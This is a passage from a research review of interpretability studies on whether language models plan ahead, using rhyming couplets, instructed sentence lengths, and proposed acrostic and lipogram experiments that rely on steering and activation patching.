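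As in a terminal acrostic, a model could produce some of this effect without lookahead, by ending the line when a suitable word happens to come up. If we removed that word, the rest of the line would still make it likely. Steered changes that begin several words earlier are harder to explain this way, because the model writes different words before the rhyming word is available.

The researchers traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. On four couplets, the researchers left the model unsteered and replaced only the output of these two heads with their output under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and steered wording.

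Steering toward a rhyme family is easier than steering toward one word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in *light* instead of *night*, or the reverse, they could change the probability by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to represent particular words such as *rabbit*, while these open models mainly represent the rhyme sound. A terminal acrostic also fixes only a property of each line's last word, so planning that property without choosing a specific word could be enough.

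### Forward planning without much backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They generated 985 first lines with Qwen3 32B and had the Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowels had to match.

In their account, the rhyme has little influence on how a larger model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal the line is about to end become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sounds of its last word, and copy those sounds forward. To test this, the researchers boosted the line-end features when the second line had just begun. Models above 0.6B parameters then rhymed more than two words too early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

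The researchers next suppressed the features for the original sound and boosted those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the words a model wrote before the rhyme with and without steering toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both versions and had the model complete each one while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered words had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have appeared more often after them, but it appeared about equally often after both versions. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the middle of the line more than random sampling did, but these changes apparently didn't make the new rhyme much more likely.

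Maar and colleagues tested some of the same Qwen3 models and found successful backward planning, so the difference probably comes from the methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering toward the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any remaining preference for the rhyme had to come from the second line. Hanna and Ameisen's search also missed many rhyme features, so some of the original rhyme may have survived their intervention.

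They did find some backward planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the 14B model had a feature for an upcoming word, such as *night*, before writing "in the night". Boosting such features in neutral stories sometimes changed the words leading up to the target. In one story, "saw a cat and started to follow it" became "saw a cat in the night", and steering toward *dream* produced phrases like "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that included the target word and was adapted to fit it.

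### The line break

If a model has already moved information about the rhyme to the line break, it can write the second line without going back to the last word of the first. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this transfer in 14 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

They first trained probes to predict the second rhyming word from the activations at each position, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew steadily from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In ordinary text, probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight places ahead, so the signal was specific to verse.

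Then they used activation patching on pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in *fear*. They copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. In one successful case, the model completed "and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which rhymes with *fear*. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. Each figure comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each.

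| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of information about the rhyme at the line break. The probes also found this information in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, but changing it had almost no effect, so a successful probe does not by itself show that a model has a plan.

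When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the last word mattered mainly up to about layer 30, and the line break mattered after that. The effect peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%) and ranged from 40% to 90% for the individual pairs. Five attention heads did most of the copying from the last word to the line break, and changing only what they carried switched the rhyme 57% of the time.

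Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B. They found the same in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Together, the studies suggest that size alone doesn't explain whether a model uses the line break, since a 9B model does and a 70B model doesn't.

The information at the line break could still be just a copy of the first line's ending that the model doesn't use until it reaches the last word of the second. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results are relevant to forward planning but don't show whether the model adapts the words before the rhyme. They also point out that information might have more influence when patched in than in normal writing. Another experiment by Maar and colleagues partly answers this concern. They prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, and it still rhymed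 well. It failed only when it could attend to neither that word nor the line break. Either position is apparently enough for a rhyme, although the earlier words led toward it best when the model could attend to both.

### Two attempts at replication

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported a replication of the rabbit experiment on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a poem whose third line ended in *about* and whose fourth line stopped before its last word, after "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing features for words like *about* and injecting one for *around* raised the probability of *around* from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only at one position.

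But that position was the end of the prompt, immediately before the word the model had to write. The model had no words left to lead up to the rhyme, so the experiment tested neither kind of planning. Jacopin corrected the claim in July, explaining that later experiments had found no effect at the line break. The correction also narrowed a claim that planning could be seen only with transcoders. Six simpler methods had failed in the April experiments, but Maar and colleagues had redirected rhymes with ordinary steering.

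Jacopin's September paper tested four models, from 0.6B to 2.6B parameters, on writing a whole line, with 8,640 lines sampled in total. Injecting a feature at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". That line still keeps the original rhyme, since the poem's third line ended in *about*.

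The transcoder features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on them. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The model ended only about 28% of its lines in the right rhyme to begin with, so copying even a perfect plan at the line break could not have switched nearly all of them, but it should have switched far more than 11.

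Jacopin does not treat this as refuting the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, since that model is presumably much larger. His result also agrees with Ma and Rui's work on open models, which found almost no effect at the line break in any model below 27B, although changing the last word often switched the rhyme. Jacopin's patching did not change the last word, so later words could still attend to it. His result shows that Gemma 2 2B doesn't carry the rhyme at the line break, but the model could still use the last word to prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead.

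### Where the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. In Llama 3's 8B model, for example, changing the last word of the first line usually changes the rhyme, but changing the line break doesn't. Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning, provided the earlier words also lead toward the rhyme. Ma and Rui say the model just keeps referring back to the last word. Hanna and Ameisen would also ask whether a representation of the future rhyme makes the earlier words fit it better. All three groups could be right about how the model works and still disagree about whether it plans.

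Model size seems to matter, but its effect depends on the measure. Qwen3 models use *an* reliably only at 14B. Maar and colleagues found that larger models generally rhymed better and showed more backward planning, but they found some backward planning at 1B too. The line break's influence doesn't grow gradually with size. It is close to zero in all of Ma and Rui's models except Gemma 3 27B. None of these studies covers the frontier models of 2026, which may plan further ahead.

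The studies agree more closely about how far ahead a rhyme affects the line than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme began to matter near the end of the second line. The attention heads in Gemma 2 9B also had their main effect there, and most of the steered changes began two to four words before the rhyme. The best evidence that a future word can shape almost a whole line still comes from a few poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

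Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan further ahead. During training, the model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct preceding words, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts *a* where the text has *an*, it is penalized slightly for that one word, but it still predicts *accountant* after *an*. A model does have to continue from its own mistakes in reinforcement learning on texts it has written, so such training might encourage planning. Maar and colleagues found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which fits this idea, though instruction tuning doesn't always include reinforcement learning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were much better at choosing *is*, but slightly worse at choosing *an*.

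## Does an instruction in the prompt set the target of that planning?

In the experiments on rhymes and articles, models inferred their targets from the text. Nobody told Claude 3.5 Haiku to end its line in *rabbit*, or Qwen3 to write *accountant*. But in an acrostic, the prompt states the target, for example that the second sentence must end in a word beginning with u.

Researchers need a stated target to test whether an instruction makes a model plan ahead. Models have read many couplets, and one that has learned to lead up to rhymes in verse may do so whatever the prompt requests. That skill might not extend to an arbitrary letter that nothing else in the text suggests. Researchers also can't change a target the model infers from the text without changing the text itself. Replacing *fright* with *fear* in the first line of a couplet, for example, changes the meaning as well as the rhyme.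 With a stated target, they can change one letter in the instruction and keep the topic the same, so any systematic difference in the sentence has to come from the instruction.

However, forward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, is less informative when the prompt states a whole word. If the prompt contains *telescope*, the model's representation of that token counts as forward planning as soon as the model copies the word at the end of its sentence. Whether *telescope* affects the earlier words in that sentence matters much more. An instruction that gives only a letter requires more of the model, which has to choose the word itself.

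### A ten-word sentence ending in *telescope*

The closest existing study is *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). They gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". This prompt states both a length and a last word, but their experiments examine the length.

Sentences of up to ten words almost always had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly in longer sentences, and at 24 words the median error was below four words. These figures don't measure how natural the sentences were, so a model that stopped abruptly and added *telescope* would score as well as one that led up to it.

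To find out where the model keeps the length, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts with the same last word and different lengths. They chose pairs for which the model began both sentences in the same way, as in this invented example:

> Last night my father showed us Saturn through his telescope.
>
> Last night my father showed us Saturn through his old and rather dusty telescope.

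The sentences have ten and fourteen words and share their first nine. The researchers would give the model the fourteen-word prompt and the nine shared words, after which it would normally continue with *old*. They would then replace some of its activations in the prompt with ones from the ten-word prompt and check whether the score of *telescope* rose. If it did, the length information from the ten-word prompt was making the model more likely to end the sentence early.

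They replaced the activations in one layer at a time, either at the number or at the token "-word" that follows it. At "-word", the replacement started to work at around layer 4, so the model had copied the length from the number to that token by then. It stopped working after layer 18 of 80. The model apparently last reads the length from "-word" at layer 18, since changing it in later layers would still have an effect if they read it.

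The instructed length therefore affects when the sentence ends. The experiment doesn't show how reliably it does so, because the researchers scaled each prompt's scores so that the most effective layer scored 1. A transplant could score 1 without making *telescope* the most likely next word.

### Three heads that count down

If the model last reads the length at layer 18, some of that layer's attention heads must carry it to the words of the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much of each head's output at a given word came from the "-word" token. Only three of the 64 heads stood out. Head 28's contribution was largest fairly early in the sentence, head 24's grew in the middle, and head 30's was largest at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the last word in both short and long sentences.

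The heads seem to compare the current position with the target length. An attention head computes a key for every earlier token and a query for the current one, and it reads most from tokens whose keys match the query. Here, the key reflects the target length and the query reflects the current position. For heads 24 and 30, the match is closest when the position about equals the length. Head 28 matches earlier positions with longer lengths, which would explain why it becomes active sooner. The researchers measured these matches on strings of 5 to 49 random characters, not on sentences. They report the same geometry in earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to break lines in fixed-width text.

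The evidence for the heads is weaker than the evidence for the transplanted length, because the researchers identified the heads by the size of their output and don't report switching them off. Doing so would show whether the model then overruns the requested length or whether other parts of the network can also track the length.

### Stated and inferred lengths

The model can also infer a length. In another experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks (the marks often used around code), followed by a third string. If the model has detected the pattern, it should predict that the third string will end at the same length.

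The strings in the main prompt had 30, 40 or 50 characters. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings. This result is more direct than the one for sentences because the researchers recorded where the closing mark became the most likely next token.

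They then compared the keys for stated and inferred lengths. The stated lengths came from the "-word" token in prompts like "Write a 10-word sentence", and the inferred ones came from the closing marks of random strings and DNA sequences. For each length of one type, they found the length of another type with the most similar key. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope works like a conversion rate between units, such as words and characters.

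All three countdown heads use the same set of keys, so they should attend similarly to similar keys. But this comparison is only observational. A stronger test would copy the activations for a stated length into the end of a string and check whether the next string stops at the corresponding point.

If the model does treat the two alike, an instruction can set a target for a mechanism that the model also uses without instructions. The researchers looked for other uses of this mechanism by running probes, built from the output of layer 18, on ordinary text and chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of quoted tweets, table cells and long hexadecimal codes, and during haikus, whose lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. In one conversation, they responded to a sequence of coin tosses whose length the model had announced in its own reply, so a length that the model states itself may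 work like one in the prompt. However, the researchers hand-picked these examples from the strongest responses, and the examples don't show that the model used the signal in each case.

The length study does not show that letters work in the same way, with an instructed u entering the mechanism that models use for rhyme sounds. Lengths have a natural order and apply to all kinds of text, whereas an instruction about the first letter of the last word is rare and has no obvious counterpart in ordinary prose.

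### Whether *telescope* shapes the sentence

When the number of words is fixed, the countdown could help with the rule tracking that a terminal acrostic needs, because these heads carry information about when the last word is due while it is still several words away. Lookahead would also require the model to use that information, together with the required word or letter, to choose the words in between.

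The patching experiment can't show whether the model does this. Both prompts in a pair end in the same word, so the experiment never changes *telescope*. The words before it are also the same by selection. "Showed us Saturn through his" clearly suits a telescope, but that might be because the instruction shaped the whole sentence, or merely because *telescope* appeared in the prompt and led the model to write about astronomy.

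Selecting pairs with the same opening also hides any effect of the requested length on earlier words. In the example, the model writes the same nine words whether the sentence should end after ten words or fourteen. If most pairs were like this, the length would seem to matter only once the sentence could end. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were excluded.

An extension would keep the ten-word length and replace *telescope* with *umbrella*. If the instructed word guides the sentence, transplanting its activations should change *Saturn* and *through* as well as the ending. This test requires no knowledge of spelling, so it would make sense to run it before testing acrostics.

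### Instructions and letters in other studies

A limited search found no study of a model's internals while it writes an acrostic or lipogram, and none that changes an instructed last word and examines the effect on the words before it. The closest work on letters is the acronym study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, in which GPT-2 copied initials that were already in the prompt.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report several experiments on how instructions affect a model's activations. They used a method called the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to write, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the method first computes

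$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$. The average covers a thousand text samples. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of a token $v$ is then $u_v \cdot J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$, where $u_v$ is the token's output list.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of *crookedly*, the lens ranked *orange* first in several layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed *nine* and then *seven*. An instruction can therefore keep a concept active while the model writes about something else, as a terminal acrostic would require.

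But mentioning the concept had nearly the same effect as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it about as active as a mention did, though calling it irrelevant left it much less active. A letter named in an acrostic prompt could likewise become active even if the model doesn't follow the rule. The model was also copying a fixed text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the concept would influence its choice of words.

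In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose lines had 46 characters and asked for the first letter of that number's name. It answered F, for *forty-six*. When they replaced its representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties, it answered S. The model could thus find the first letter of a word it never wrote. An acrostic requires the opposite step, finding a word that starts with a given letter.

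When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers had no effect. The model must have represented the line length in a form the lens didn't pick up. A study of acrostics that used only this lens could miss a planned letter for the same reason.

They also found planning in a couplet, where the model inferred the target. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed *fight* at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping *fight* for *light* produced "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. This is only one example, and they applied the swap at every position, so it doesn't show where the model stored the plan.

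### Proposed experiment: changing one letter of a terminal acrostic

The experiments from here on are proposals. The simplest uses two prompts. One asks for three sentences of exactly five words each, whose last words begin with s, u and n, in that order. The other is identical except that the letters are s, t and n. Listing the letters separately means the model doesn't have to spell a word, and it avoids suggesting a topic, as *sun* might.

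The researcher supplies the same first sentence in both cases, such as "We reached camp by six", and the model writes the second sentence without reasoning first. It might write "Nobody had brought an umbrella" for u and "Nobody had brought a towel" for t. Llama 3.1 70B's countdown mechanism is partly known, so it would be a good candidate if it ends the second sentence correctly often enough to study.

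To measure whether the first four words lead toward the required letter, the researcher removes the instruction and has the model predict the fifth word. If $w$ stands for the text so far, the measure is

$$R(w) = \log\frac{P(\text{next word begins with t} \mid w)}{P(\text{next word begins with u} \mid w)}.$$

Suppose the model gives u-words a probability of 50% and t-words 0.1% after "Nobody had brought an". Then $R$ is about −6.2. If it gives u-words 1% and t-words 10% after "Nobody had brought a", $R$ is about 2.3.

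Averaging $R$ over many sentences would show whether the letter affects the earlier words, before any patching. The average should include sentences that end in the wrong letter. Leaving them out would favour sentences that happened to suit the letter, and would make a model without lookahead seem to have some.

Patching can then show when the letter has its effect. The researcher runs the u-prompt and replaces some of its activations with ones from the t-prompt, in one of three ways:

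| Activations replaced | Prediction if the model consults the letter only at the last word | Prediction if the letter guides the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, throughout the second sentence | The sentence ends in a t-word, but $R$ stays the same | The sentence ends in a t-word and $R$ rises |
| The full stop before the second sentence | No change | $R$ rises if the model keeps its plan there; no change if it keeps rereading the instruction |
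| The instruction, only while the model chooses the last word | The sentence ends in a t-word as often as when the replacement lasts throughout | T-words are less frequent or fit badly, as in "Nobody had brought an towel" |

The full stop is comparable to the line break in a couplet, where most models carry little usable information about the rhyme. Finding no effect at the full stop would therefore be weak evidence against lookahead.

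To measure how many words ahead the model prepares, the researcher could also switch the instruction from u to t after the first, second or third word. If switching after the second word gives the same results as switching before the sentence begins, the letter did not influence the first two words.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first compares prompts with the letters s, u, t and s, t, u. These mention the same letters but require different ones in the second sentence, so the mention alone can't explain a difference between them. The second uses an ordinary acrostic with the same letters, where replacing the instruction should change the first word of the second sentence. If it doesn't, the transplant has failed to carry the letter, and the result from the terminal acrostic would be uninformative.

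### Proposed experiment: avoiding *Las* in a lipogram

The corresponding experiment for a lipogram would test whether the model avoids allowed words that are likely to lead to banned ones. One prompt would ban e and the other z, and the model would continue "Tom is living in" under each. Both bans allow *Boston* and *Las*, but only the ban on e makes *Las* a bad choice, because the likely next word, *Vegas*, contains an e.

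In the earlier example with invented probabilities, an uninstructed model preferred *Las*, with a ratio of *Boston* to *Las* of 0.75. A model that checks only the word it is about to write should keep roughly this ratio under both bans. With perfect lookahead, the ratio under the ban on e would rise to about 34, or 45 times as high. If $r_e$ and $r_z$ are the ratios under the two bans, then

$$\frac{\log r_e - \log r_z}{\log 45}$$

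is 0 without lookahead and 1 with perfect lookahead. A model whose ratio rose from 0.75 to 5 would score about 0.5. For real pairs of words, the researcher would replace 45 with an estimate, obtained by letting the uninstructed model continue many times from each word and counting how often an e appears.

For the patching test, the researcher would run the prompt that bans e, but transplant the instruction from the prompt that bans z while the model chooses the word after *in*. *Denver* should become more likely whether or not the model looks ahead, which would confirm that the transplant works. *Las* should gain on *Boston* only if the model had been looking ahead.

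The test would need many such pairs, because a model could treat "Las Vegas" as a single name that contains an e. This objection applies less to grammatical traps like "by far".

Suppressing the representation of *Vegas* before the model chooses could help show whether the model anticipates that word or has only learned from lipograms to avoid *Las*. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with sentences that implied a country, such as one about the Louvre and croissants. They asked the model to name a country the sentence did *not* describe. When they suppressed the representation of *France* between about 38% and 54% of the way through the network, the model wrongly named the implied country about five times as often. It could still name that country when asked to, so it evidently used the representation to avoid the word.

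If a model avoids *Las* in the same way, suppressing *Vegas* at a similar depth should make *Las* more likely. If the representation of *Vegas* only promotes the name of the city, suppressing it should make *Las* less likely. If nothing changes, the model may have learned to avoid *Las* without representing *Vegas*, or the lens may have failed to detect the representation, as it did with the line lengths.
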